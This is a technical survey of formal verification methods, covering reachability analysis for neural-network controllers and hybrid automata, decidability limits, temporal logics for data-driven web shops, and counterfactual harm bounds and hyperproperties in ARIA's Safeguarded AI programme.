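These intervals are an over-approximation: like SLAM's Boolean programs, they cover everything that can happen but also some things that cannot, such as the front car having its lowest possible speed and the rear car its highest at every moment. The method therefore misses no violations but can raise false alarms. If the computed sets contain a violation, the tool has to report "unknown" unless it can find a real run that breaks the rule.

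The network also adds errors. Suppose a unit subtracts one input from another, and both lie between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives the range −1 to 1 for the result, even if the two inputs are always equal and the result is always 0. Avoiding such errors altogether takes a lot of computation, because exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete.

Errors also build up over time, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. For example, if a system rotates a square by 45 degrees in each step, the true set keeps its size, but a tool that can store only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a box whose sides are √2 times as long. After 50 steps, the sides are 2²⁵ (more than 33 million) times too long. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach avoid this error by using shapes that can tilt or bend, but they still have to round outwards when the equations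 are nonlinear. A controller that makes all runs converge quickly can offset the growth.

The errors can grow too large for a tool to prove safety, as in a spacecraft docking benchmark. The craft must keep its speed below a limit that shrinks as it approaches its target. Simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and no tool has verified the full problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. At worst, the craft starts at a speed of 0.396, where the limit is 0.403, so even a tiny error makes the tool report a possible violation. JuliaReach did prove the requirement after halving the range of starting speeds in each direction.

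Splitting the starting set into small boxes reduces the errors, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for a quadrotor drone and took almost an hour. Training the network differently can help more. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. None of the networks in the competition has more than a thousand neurons.

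### Where decidability ends

Better shapes and smaller boxes cannot remove the problem entirely, because no algorithm can decide reachability for some hybrid automata. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) located the boundary between these automata and those for which an algorithm can always decide it.

The analysis starts from rectangular automata, in which a fixed interval for each variable defines every guard, reset and rate of change. The example is a water tank. With the valve in one position, the level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second, and in the other it rises by 1 to 3. If the level starts between 10 and 12 centimetres and falls for two seconds, it ends up between 10 − 8 = 2 and 12 − 4 = 8. Each such step is exact, unlike the steps for the cruise controller.

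A rectangular automaton is initialised if every transition that changes a variable's range of rates also resets that variable to a value from a fixed interval. The water level in a tank cannot jump, but a model of the tank is still initialised if the valve switches only at fixed levels, such as 10 and 20, because resetting the level to 10 when it is already 10 changes nothing. If a timer switches the valve instead, the level at that moment can vary, and the automaton is not initialised.

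Reachability for initialised rectangular automata is PSPACE-complete, as it is for timed automata. The algorithm replaces each variable with two, one for its lowest possible value and one for its highest. These two have fixed rates, so a change of units turns them into clocks. An automaton with n variables becomes a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks.

Adding just one variable to a timed automaton can make the problem undecidable. This happens if the variable can switch between two rates without a reset, like a stopwatch that can pause and then continue. It also happens if the variable has a constant rate other than 1 and either guards may compare variables or transitions may copy one variable into another.

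### How a clock can store a counter

The proof uses two-counter programs, as does the proof that CTL is undecidable on Petri nets. Henzinger and colleagues store each counter in a clock. If the extra variable z has rates 2 and 1, a counter value u is stored as the clock value 2 × (1/2)ᵘ, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting one from the counter means doubling the clock value.

The automaton works in rounds of four time units. In this example, clock c starts at 0.5, which stands for the counter value 2:

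| Time | What happens | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the first round starts, and z runs at rate 2 | 0.5 | any value |
| 3.5 | c reaches 4, and the automaton resets both variables | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | the second round starts, and z switches to rate 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | z reaches 4, and the automaton resets both variables | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | the second round ends | 1 | 1 |

The clock now holds 1, so the counter has gone from 2 to 1. This works because z changes its rate at time 4 but keeps its value. An initialised automaton would reset z at that point and erase the value. Using the two rates in the opposite order halves the clock value and so adds one to the counter. To test whether the counter is zero, a guard checks whether the clock value is 2.

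With two such clocks, the automaton can run any computer program, so reachability is undecidable for automata of this kind.

Weakening the logic does not solve the problem for hybrid models as it did for MTL, where exact delays in the *formula* caused the undecidability. The invariant G ¬bad fails exactly when a bad state is reachable, and a logic that cannot express even this invariant is of little use for safety. An engineer therefore has to restrict the model or accept a weaker kind of answer.

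### Restrictions that help

One option is to use a procedure that may never stop. In a linear hybrid automaton, linear inequalities describe the guards, resets and rates of change, so a tool can compute each successor set exactly. The tool HyTech repeats this step until it reaches a bad state or finds no new states. It will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but it may run forever on a safe system.

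O-minimal hybrid systems, which Gerardo Lafferriere, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry introduced around 2000, allow richer motion. Variables can follow polynomial or exponential curves, for example, but cannot oscillate forever. However, every transition must reset all continuous variables to values from a fixed set, so these variables cannot carry a count across a transition. Each such system behaves like a finite graph. If its description uses only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, an algorithm can construct that graph and decide reachability.

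Thomas Brihaye and co-authors showed in 2011 that a fixed time limit also makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata without initialisation, as long as no rate is negative. In the counter construction, each subtraction takes eight time units, so a limit of 80 allows at most ten. If variables can both rise and fall, the problem is undecidable even with a time limit.

Finally, an engineer can accept answers that may be wrong by a small amount. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke developed this idea in 2012 and called it delta-decidability. The user chooses a tolerance δ and limits the time, the number of transitions and the range of each variable. The algorithm then always answers either that the system is safe or that a version of it, with formulas changed by at most δ, is unsafe. When the system is safe but close to a violation, both answers can be correct.

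The second answer may be a false alarm, but unlike "unknown", it shows that the safety margin is no larger than the tolerance. Tolerances also undermine the counter construction, because the undecidability proof depends on a precision that no physical system has. With δ = 0.001, the clock values for all counters from 11 upwards are less than δ apart, so a small disturbance could turn one into another.

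### A linear loop that nobody can decide

Hard questions remain even without continuous time, transitions between locations or open choices. Take the sequence that begins 1, 1 and continues with

uₙ₊₂ = uₙ₊₁ − 2uₙ.

Its next terms are −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17, −11, 23, 45 and −1. Suppose −1 is the unsafe value. It occurs at positions 3, 5 and 13. The terms keep changing sign and tend to grow in magnitude, so it is not obvious whether −1 will occur again. Number theorists have proved that it does not, but no known method settles every question of this kind.

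In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous k terms, and the smallest such k is the order. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given integer sequence of this kind contains a zero. Adding 1 to every term of the example gives a sequence of order 3 whose zeros are the unsafe positions. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) gives an equivalent problem, deciding whether a program loop that updates integer variables by linear formulas ever stops. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) describes the Skolem problem geometrically, as deciding whether the successive states of a discrete linear system ever land on a given hyperplane.

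Algorithms exist for the Skolem problem for sequences of order up to 4. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) confirms that the problem was still open for order 5 in September 2026. Researchers use it as a benchmark of hardness, so if an algorithm for another problem would also solve the Skolem problem, they don't expect to find one soon. *On the Complexity of the Skolem Problem at Low Orders* (2025) notes that even the bounded version is NP-hard.

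The difficulty is knowing when to stop looking. Apart from degenerate cases, which an algorithm can separate out, a sequence that is not zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros. But the known proofs do not show how to find the last one. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, propose that every zero comes before position

exp(exp(10 H log H)),

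where H is the largest of the order and the absolute values of the coefficients and first k terms. They prove this for all sequences with large enough H on the assumption that certain prime numbers are never too far apart, which strengthens a conjecture from 1936. A checker could then compute all the terms up to the bound. For H = 12, however, the bound has more than 10¹²⁹ digits, so such an algorithm would be of no practical use.

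Most safety requirements are inequalities, such as "this quantity never becomes negative". For linear recurrences, checking such a requirement is decidable up to order 5, and whether it is decidable at higher orders is an open question. Many practical cases are much easier. If a stable system returns to zero after every disturbance and the safety limit is positive, a checker can calculate a time after which the system cannot reach the limit, then test the finitely many steps before that time.

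### Barrier certificates

One can also prove safety for all time without computing any reachable set. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed in 2004 to look for a barrier certificate, a function B that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. One version has three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B = 0, the system's motion makes B decrease.

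Let x be the difference between a car's speed and its set speed, and suppose that a simple controller gives

x′ = −x + w,

where w stands for wind and hills and can take any value between −1 and 1 at any time. The car starts with x between −1 and 1, and a difference of 3 or more in either direction is unsafe. Try B(x) = x² − 4.

B is at most 1 − 4 = −3 at the start and at least 9 − 4 = 5 at unsafe states. Its rate of change is 2x × x′ = −2x² + 2xw. Where B is zero, at x = 2 and x = −2, this rate is at most −8 + 4 = −4, so B decreases whatever the wind does.

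To become unsafe, a run would have to take B from below zero to above it. B would then have to be zero at some moment without decreasing, which the third condition rules out, so the car never becomes unsafe. In a hybrid automaton, each location can have its own function, and a further condition ensures that no transition takes B from zero or below to a positive value. Certificates for probabilistic claims constrain the expected value of such a function instead.

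Tools search for B among functions of a chosen form, such as polynomials up to some degree. If the search fails, the system may still be safe. In this example, a tool that tries only functions of the form B(x) = px + q finds no certificate, because no straight line is positive at −3 and at 3 but at most zero in between. The system is safe, though, and a search among quadratic functions would succeed.

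*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses an invariant in a similar way to prove a simpler cruise control model safe without a time limit. Let p be the distance between the cars and v its rate of change, which is negative when they get closer. The invariant is

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²,

where B is now the strongest braking relative to the front car. It means that an emergency stop is still possible. The controller may always brake with full force. It may leave the relative speed unchanged only if the distance will still be large enough 0.1 seconds later, that is, if 2B(p + 0.1v) > v².

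The proof covers every controller that obeys these rules, including a neural network. A verifier only has to check the network's individual decisions, so errors do not build up over 50 steps. However, the example sets B to 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. With that value, a car closing in at 20 metres per second needs only 2 metres to avoid a collision, compared with 25 metres for a more realistic value of 8.

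## Specifications about data in a web shop

A web shop's state includes a database that can hold any number of customers, products and orders. Many of the shop's rules concern individual entries in this database. For example, an order may ship only if the customer has paid for that order in full.

Propositional temporal logic can state only a weaker rule, ¬ship W paid. If a customer pays 20 dollars for a cable and the shop then ships a laptop that nobody has paid for, the run satisfies this formula because a payment came before the shipment. The login rule for LLM agents has the same gap, since an agent could log in one customer and then fetch another's record. For ten orders, an engineer could write ten rules, from ¬ship₁ W paid₁ to ¬ship₁₀ W paid₁₀. But the number of orders has no limit, so no finite formula can cover them all this way.

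### The rule in first-order temporal logic

First-order temporal logic replaces the basic facts with statements about objects and allows quantifiers over those objects. The rule becomes

∀x (¬ship(x) W ∃z (pay(x, z) ∧ price(x, z))).

Here ship(x) means that order x ships, pay(x, z) that the customer pays amount z for x, and price(x, z) that x costs z. The quantifier ∀x is outside the temporal operator, so x refers to the same order at payment and at shipment. ∃z can be inside, because the amount matters only at the moment of payment.

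Such a formula is easy to get wrong. Vianu (2009), in *Automatic Verification of Database-Driven Systems*, writes the rule for products as G (paid B shipped), where φ B ψ ("φ before ψ") abbreviates ¬(¬φ U ψ). Taken literally, this forbids all shipping. At the moment a product ships, ¬paid U shipped is true whatever happened earlier, so "paid B shipped" is false, yet G requires it at every moment. Deutsch, Sui and Vianu (2007), in *Specification and verification of data-driven Web applications*, correctly omit the G. Both versions refer to products, not individual orders, so neither prevents a shop from shipping two laptops for one payment. Preventing this requires order numbers and a further rule that no order ships twice.

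### WAVE and its computer shop

Alin Deutsch, Victor Vianu and co-authors at the University of California, San Diego, built WAVE, a verifier for such rules, and first described it in 2005. It checks formulas in LTL-FO, a version of first-order temporal logic in which quantifiers appear only inside statements about a single state, or as ∀ at the front of the formula.

The main example is a shop that sells computers. Customers register, log in and search for laptops by memory, disk and display. They then fill a cart, pay, and sometimes cancel, and an administrator ships the orders. The site has 19 pages, and each page has rules in first-order logic for the options it offers, the data the shop stores, the actions the shop takes and the page that follows. The tables of products and users stay the same during a run, but the verifier is not given their contents, so a property must hold for every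 possible database. Typical properties are that no product ships before payment of the right amount, that reaching one page always leads to another, and that the next page is never ambiguous.

*WAVE* (Deutsch and Vianu, 2008) lists three more test sites, modelled on Expedia, Barnes & Noble and a motorcycle Grand Prix site. The checks took less than a minute, and Vianu says such checks typically take seconds. These results suggest that the method can handle sites of realistic complexity. They don't show whether the real sites contain errors, because the researchers wrote the specifications themselves to imitate the sites' main features. The method is best suited to tools such as WebML, which generate a site's code from this kind of specification.

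### Checking every database without building one

One unpaid item that ships is enough to refute the shipping rule. WAVE replaces x with a constant c that stands for this item. "The customer pays the right price for c" and "c ships" are then either true or false in each state, so the checker can build an ordinary Büchi automaton for the negated formula. It still has to deal with the infinite number of databases and states.

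Suppose that a faulty shop has three rules:

- chosen(x) ← pick(x): the shop stores every item the customer picks.
- funds ← ∃x ∃z (pay(x, z) ∧ price(x, z)): after any payment at the right price, the shop notes that it has been paid.
- ship(x) ← chosen(x) ∧ funds: the shop then ships every stored item.

A checker can find the error with two placeholders, v₁ and v₂:

| Step | Customer's input | Assumption about the database | Result |
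|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick(c) | none | the shop stores chosen(c) |
| 2 | pay(v₁, v₂) | price(v₁, v₂) is true | the shop stores funds |
| 3 | none | none | the shop ships c |

If c is the laptop, v₁ the cable and v₂ 20 dollars, this is the mistake from the beginning of the section. WAVE makes only the assumptions about the database that each step needs, and it can reuse v₁ and v₂ for other values later.

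This shortcut is valid if the shop and the property are *input-bounded*, which means that every quantified variable occurs in the customer's current or previous input and not in any fact about what the shop has stored or done. The rule for "funds" satisfies this condition because x and z both occur in the payment. A rule that tests whether the cart contains anything, ∃x cart(x), violates it. A separate condition allows menus to use stored facts only about fixed constants. A shop therefore cannot offer a menu of the items in the cart, but it can list all products and react only to those in the cart.

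Each kind of input supplies at most one row of data per step. If the only input is a payment with two columns, the current and previous inputs contain at most four values. The checker needs symbols for these values and the constants, including c. Nothing the shop has stored about other values can affect what happens to c. The assumptions made at different steps therefore never conflict, and Deutsch and Vianu note that some very large database makes all of them true.

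If the number of columns per table has a fixed limit, checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL on finite models. Without a limit, it can take exponential memory. The shop's product table has seven columns, so with ten symbols there are 10⁷ possible rows, and each may or may not be in the table.

### How a shop can simulate a counter machine

Without these restrictions, a shop can run any program with two counters. It needs two tables, A and B, and the number of rows in each is the value of a counter:

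- To add one to A, the customer enters a value that is not yet in A, and the shop inserts it.
- To subtract one, the customer picks a value in A, and the shop deletes it.
- To test for zero, the shop evaluates ¬∃x A(x).

The shop also stores the current line of the program, and it waits if the customer enters nothing. The shop can reach the line "halt" exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can check even the propositional formula G ¬halt for all shops. Input-boundedness rules out this construction because the zero test quantifies over stored data and the menus depend on it.

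Deutsch and colleagues show that relaxing the restrictions even slightly makes checking undecidable again. If menus can use stored facts freely, a shop can keep the tape of a Turing machine in a table with four columns. Each row records a square, the symbol on it, the machine's state if the head is there, and the next square. Checking also becomes undecidable if rules can use all earlier inputs instead of just the latest.

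Key constraints, such as "each product has only one price", are more awkward because they are common in real databases. With keys, a table can store a string as a chain in which every value has one successor and one letter. Two cursors can then move along the chain and test whether two sequences of words spell the same string. Deciding whether such sequences exist is Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable, so verification with keys is undecidable too. If a verifier ignores the keys, its proofs are still correct, but a counterexample may depend on a product with two prices.

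Branching-time requirements, such as that a customer can always get back to the cart (AG EF cart), are also hard to check. For input-bounded shops, checking such CTL formulas is undecidable, because "on some path" and "on all paths" can act as quantifiers over the customer's inputs. Even CTL* formulas can be checked in exponential memory, however, if the shop stores only yes-or-no facts, the formula uses only these facts, and no rule refers to earlier inputs.

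The San Diego researchers also studied sites that send each other messages, such as a shop and a payment provider. Vianu reports that checking these sites is decidable if the message queues have limited length and can lose messages, but undecidable if no message ever gets lost. Unreliable memory makes the problem easier here, as it does for MTL on finite runs.

### A limit on the data in each state

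One way to restore decidability is to limit how many different values the database can contain at once. Babak Bagheri Hariri and co-authors took this approach in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (2012). Their systems can call outside services that supply new values, such as transaction numbers, so a single run can go through infinitely many values even if each state contains only a few.

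Suppose a shop can have at most 100 open orders and deletes each order when it ships. Over the years it may handle millions of orders, but two successive states together never contain more than 200 order numbers. If the rules only test whether numbers are equal, a checker can reuse the numbers of deleted orders for new ones, which makes the graph finite. The counter machine no longer works, because its tables cannot grow beyond the limit.

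The specification language, a first-order version of the µ-calculus, also needs a restriction. The µ-calculus is a branching-time logic that can express everything in CTL*. In the first-order version, quantifiers range over the values in the current state. A formula can refer to a value later only if that value has stayed in the database in the meantime. Without this condition, the problem is undecidable again. A formula can therefore follow an order from creation to shipment but cannot compare it with one that the shop deleted last year. A shop that keeps all its old orders does not qualify, because its database grows without limit. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system stays below some limit, but a programmer can enforce one by rejecting new orders when 100 are open.

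### One free variable under a temporal operator

Another approach restricts how formulas can refer to objects over time. A formula is *monodic* if every part of it that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The shipping rule is monodic because only x is free in the part with W. The formula ∀x ∀y G (paid(x, y) → F received(x, y)) requires that a customer x who has paid for a product y eventually receives it. It is not monodic because both x and y are free in F received(x, y).

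*Decidable fragments of first-order temporal logics* (Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev, 2000) reduces the satisfiability of monodic formulas to that of certain formulas in ordinary first-order logic. The first problem is decidable wherever the second is. *On the computational complexity of decidable fragments of first-order linear temporal logics* (Hodkinson, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2003) shows that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for monodic formulas with at most two variables, which include the shipping rule.

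The exponential memory comes from the number of kinds of object. If a formula mentions n properties of a single order, there are up to 2ⁿ kinds of order, and a description of one moment needs a bit for each kind to record whether any such order exists. With two free variables, a formula could also require that a table of pairs never change:

∀x ∀y G (next(x, y) ↔ X next(x, y)),

where ↔ means "if and only if". The orders can then form a permanent row, which can serve as the tape of a Turing machine.

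These results show how to detect contradictory requirements. To check a shop this way, an engineer would also have to describe the shop in monodic formulas, which cannot carry a table of customer-product pairs from one step to the next. Branching time needs a further restriction, because Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2002), in *Decidable and undecidable fragments of first-order branching temporal logics*, proved that satisfiability for first-order CTL* is undecidable even with a single variable. They also found decidable fragments in which temporal operators and path quantifiers apply only to formulas with at most one free variable, and ∀x and ∃x apply only to formulas about states, not those about single runs.

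### One stored value

Freeze LTL has no quantifiers over objects. Each event carries one value, such as an order number. The operator ↓ stores the current value, and ↑ is true wherever the current value equals the stored one. If every order begins with a "create" event, the shipping rule without amounts is

G (create → ↓ (¬(ship ∧ ↑) W (paid ∧ ↑))).

The formula stores the order number at creation and forbids shipping that order until someone pays for it. Similarly, G (create → ↓ X G ¬(create ∧ ↑)) requires that the shop never give two orders the same number.

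Stéphane Demri and Ranko Lazić studied this logic in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, which appeared in 2009. These are the main results on whether some run satisfies a given formula:

| Formulas | Finite runs | Infinite runs |
|---|---|---|
| one stored value, future operators | decidable, but beyond any tower of exponentials | undecidable |
| one stored value, past operators too | undecidable | undecidable |
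| two stored values | undecidable | undecidable |

The undecidable cases are undecidable for model checking too.

The table resembles the one for MTL, and for a similar reason. A formula can simulate a counter by giving each "+1" event a new value and requiring a later "−1" event with the same value. A formula with one stored value and only future operators cannot require that every "−1" have an earlier "+1", so the simulated counter can increase by mistake. A past operator can rule this out.

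### Payments in instalments

The shipping rule treats an order as paid only if a single payment equals the price. To accept two payments of 600 dollars for a laptop that costs 1,200, the shop must add or subtract, which WAVE's decidable class does not allow.

*Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Dynamic Systems with Arithmetic* (Felli, Montali and Winkler, 2022) studies processes whose variables change according to linear formulas. It shows that checking finite runs is decidable if a system has a "finite summary". Roughly, finitely many formulas can then describe what the past of a run implies about the variables' current values.

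Let b be the amount the customer still owes, initially 1,200 dollars. If each payment can be any positive amount, then after one or more payments we know only that b < 1,200, so two summaries, b = 1,200 and b < 1,200, cover every run. If every instalment is exactly 100 dollars, the summaries are b = 1,200, b = 1,100 and so on. There are 13 of them if the shop stops accepting payments at zero, but infinitely many if b can keep falling. A program with two variables that it can increase, decrease and test for zero would again be a counter machine, and such systems do not have a finite summary in general.

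Felli and colleagues show that several older decidability conditions are special cases of theirs. A system also meets their condition if an engineer can split it suitably into smaller systems that each meet it. Felli and colleagues built a prototype to show that the method is feasible. *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (2023) extends this work to many other types of data. Its decidability criterion covers known classes of systems whose conditions combine database queries with arithmetic, such as "the customer's payments add up to the price in the catalogue".

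### Monitoring a single log

Checking whether a shop broke the rule in a recorded log is much easier than proving that it never will. The log contains finitely many values, all of them known. MonPoly, a monitor developed in David Basin's group at ETH Zurich, evaluates first-order temporal rules with time limits on such logs. With O for "now or at some earlier point", the shipping rule is

G ∀x (ship(x) → O ∃z (pay(x, z) ∧ price(x, z))).

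The monitor keeps a table of paid orders, looks up each order that ships, and reports any that are not in the table. If the rule requires payment within the last 30 days, the monitor can delete older rows. A shop with a million orders a day then needs about 30 million rows. The monitor can also handle instalments, since it just has to add up known amounts.

For a fixed formula, checking time grows polynomially with the size of the log, with an exponent that depends on the formula. If the log contains N values, a table for k variables can have up to Nᵏ rows. If the formula is part of the input, evaluating it is PSPACE-hard even on a single database state. MonPoly also accepts only some formulas. It has to report its results as finite tables, so it rejects a query for all numbers that do not belong to a shipped order. Future operators need a time limit, or the monitor might wait forever before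 reporting a result.

A log without violations does not show that the shop is correct. The faulty shop in the WAVE example produces such a log if the customer picks a single item and pays for it. But monitoring needs no model of the shop and works on very large amounts of data. In 2014 Basin and co-authors split logs into parts that many computers could check in parallel, and tested the method on real logs with 400 gigabytes of relevant data.

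## Counterfactual harm bounds in the Safeguarded AI proposal

The rules for the web shop describe what may happen in a single run. Some safety requirements instead compare what happens when an AI system acts with what would have happened without it. Such requirements are central to Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aims to put the guaranteed safe AI approach into practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, and the second version, by Ammann and under the same title, came out in May 2026.

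### What the programme asks of its languages

Both versions call for a common modelling language that can express differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, hybrid automata and more. Its state spaces only have to be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover them. They need not be finite, discrete or finite-dimensional. The real line qualifies because the intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2] and so on cover it. The infinite-dimensional space of all endless sequences of numbers between 0 and 1 also qualifies. The language must also allow open choices to which nobody can assign a probability.

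Such a language can express the counter programs and hybrid automata for which reachability is undecidable, so no algorithm can check even the invariant G ¬bad on every model written in it.

The specifications are just as ambitious. Dalrymple describes them as conditions on counterfactual probabilities, while Ammann describes them as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries. Both give the example of an upper bound on the probability that an AI system causes harm, relative to what would have happened if it had done nothing.

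### Harm relative to doing nothing

Suppose that an AI controller decides once whether to give a patient a drug, and that the drug may add at most 0.01 to the probability of harm. Here are two small MDPs for this decision:

| Choice | Probability of harm in model A | Probability of harm in model B |
|---|---|---|
| give the drug | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| do nothing | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Model A meets the requirement and model B does not. But PCTL formulas do not refer to individual choices, and a bound such as P≤0.05(F harmed) applies to every policy. In both models the highest probability of harm is 0.10 and the lowest is 0.02, so every PCTL formula has the same truth value in A as in B.

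If an engineer added a label recording the choice, PCTL could bound each probability separately, for example at most 0.05 with the drug and at least 0.04 without it. But a formula contains only finitely many fixed numbers, so it cannot express, for all possible values, the condition that the probability with the drug is at most 0.01 above the probability without it.

If the model and the controller are known, nobody needs a new logic to check this requirement. A tool can calculate the two probabilities and subtract one from the other. This gets harder when the environment has open choices. Suppose that the patient may have an infection, and nobody knows how likely that is:

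| Choice | Harm with an infection | Harm without an infection |
|---|---|---|
| give the drug | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| do nothing | 0.10 | 0 |

The drug adds 0.05 to the risk for a patient without an infection, but comparing worst cases misses this because the worst-case risk is 0.10 for both choices. A checker must therefore compare the two choices under the same behaviour of the environment.

Dalrymple's version is stricter still, counting cases where a person comes to harm but would have been fine if the AI had done nothing and all the other unknowns had turned out the same way. Suppose ten patients in a hundred come to harm with a drug, and ten in a hundred without it. The drug harms nobody if these are the same ten patients, but it harms 10 per cent of patients if it injures ten who have an allergy and saves ten others. The MDP is the same in both cases, because it contains only the probability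 of each outcome for each choice. If the probability of harm is p with the drug and q without it, the MDP can be used only to bound the proportion of patients harmed by the drug between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q), which is 0 to 0.10 in this example.

The world model has to include the allergy in its state to settle the question. A tool can then run two copies of the model from the same starting state with the same random events, one with the AI's actions and one without, and compute the probability that only the copy with the AI's actions ends in harm. For a finite model and fixed policies, this is an ordinary reachability problem on at most |M|² pairs of states.

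The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an AI system already runs a power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and almost any behaviour would then meet the bound.

### Information leaks and hyperproperties

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements that compare several runs. The standard example is an information leak. Suppose a service stores a secret bit and publishes one output bit. One version always publishes 0, another always publishes 1, and a leaky version publishes the secret.

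| Secret | Output of "always 0" | Output of "always 1" | Output of the leaky version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each run of the leaky version is also a run of "always 0" or "always 1", so no LTL formula can hold on all runs of those two and fail on a run of the leaky version.

HyperLTL, the logic introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula. The requirement that an outsider see the same outputs whenever the public inputs are the same is

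∀π ∀π′ ((in_π ↔ in_π′) → G (out_π ↔ out_π′)),

where out_π is the output on run π. This rejects the leaky version, but it also rejects a harmless service whose output varies for reasons unrelated to the secret. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a more permissive requirement called noninference:

∀π ∃π′ G (¬secret_π′ ∧ (in_π ↔ in_π′) ∧ (out_π ↔ out_π′)).

Every run must have a counterpart in which a dummy value replaces the secret and an outsider sees the same inputs and outputs.

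### What alternating quantifiers cost

If a formula has only "for all" quantifiers, a checker can run one copy of the model for each quantifier and search the combined graph for a violation. Two copies of a model with a million states have up to 10¹² pairs of states, but for a fixed formula the search time grows polynomially with the size of the model.

Noninference is harder to check because its quantifiers alternate from "for all" to "there is". The checker can build an automaton that reads a run π and guesses its counterpart π′ step by step, but it must then check that the automaton accepts every run of the model. The standard method complements the automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) explains that every alternation requires another complementation.

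Finkbeiner lists the costs for a fixed formula, measured in the size of the model:

| Quantifiers | Any finite model | Model without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| all of one kind | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| one alternation | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete or coNP-complete |
| k alternations, k ≥ 2 | memory grows as a tower of k − 1 exponentials | level k of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies within PSPACE |

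For LTL and CTL on finite graphs, checking a short formula takes little computation, even on a large model. The formula for noninference is also short, but checking it is PSPACE-complete in the size of the model. The complexity in the size of the formula is even higher. According to *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL* (2021), the memory required can be a tower of exponentials as high as the number of quantifier alternations.

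The worst case may be rare. *AutoHyper* (2023) tested random formulas with one to four quantifier alternations and found checking "less infeasible than the theory suggests". But random formulas may be easier to check than real security policies. Checking a formula for contradictions is also harder than in LTL, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary ∀∃ formula is satisfiable.

### Quantifying over policies

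The harm requirement compares probabilities, which HyperLTL cannot express. HyperPCTL can. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended this logic from Markov chains to MDPs by adding quantifiers over policies. If "idle" means that the AI has done nothing so far, the requirement becomes

∀σ ∀σ′ ∀s(σ) ∀s′(σ′) (start_s ∧ start_s′ ∧ P(G idle_s′) = 1 → P(F harmed_s) ≤ P(F harmed_s′) + 0.01).

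σ and σ′ are policies, and s(σ) is a state of the Markov chain that results from σ. The formula compares every policy with every policy that does nothing. In this logic, a policy also determines the environment's open choices, so the formula would compare a patient who has an infection and gets the drug with one who has no infection and gets nothing. It is therefore stricter than a requirement that compares policies only within a shared environment.

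Ábrahám and colleagues proved that model checking HyperPCTL on MDPs is undecidable in general. PCTL checkers need only the highest and lowest probabilities, and policies without memory or randomness achieve both. A HyperPCTL formula can also require that some policy achieve a value in between. Suppose a policy can either wait in a state or move to the goal. If it makes the same choice every time, it reaches the goal with probability 0 or 1. If it tosses a coin at every step, it reaches the goal with probability 1. To reach the goal with probability exactly 1/2, it must toss the coin once and remember the result, so checking a finite list of policies is no longer enough.

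The problem becomes decidable if it is restricted to policies without memory or randomness. For formulas with one policy quantifier, it is then NP-complete or coNP-complete in the number of states, depending on the quantifier. But this restriction excludes the policies in the guaranteed safe AI proposal that react to the whole history.

The undecidability result applies to the logic as a whole, but the formula above is much easier to check. It holds if the highest probability of harm under any policy is at most 0.01 above the lowest probability under a policy that does nothing. Two linear programs can compute both probabilities. Comparing policies therefore does not by itself make a harm bound intractable. The difficulty depends on how the specification links the two copies and what other conditions it places on them.

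### Common knowledge

Some requirements quantify over sets of runs. Suppose two drones must both turn left or both turn right to avoid a crash. A plan is common knowledge if both drones know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. To test this, a checker starts with a set containing only the actual run. It then repeatedly adds every run that at least one drone cannot distinguish from a run already in the set, until the set stops growing. The plan is common knowledge if it holds on every run in the final set.

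Hyper²LTL adds quantifiers over sets of runs to HyperLTL and can express this. Checking it is undecidable in general, but *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) shows that it is decidable on models without cycles. The table gives the complexity in terms of the size of the model. Formulas in the fixpoint fragment must build their sets step by step, as in the drone example.

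| Logic | Any finite model | Model without cycles | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| full Hyper²LTL | undecidable | in EXPSPACE | in PSPACE |
| fixpoint fragment | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | P-complete |

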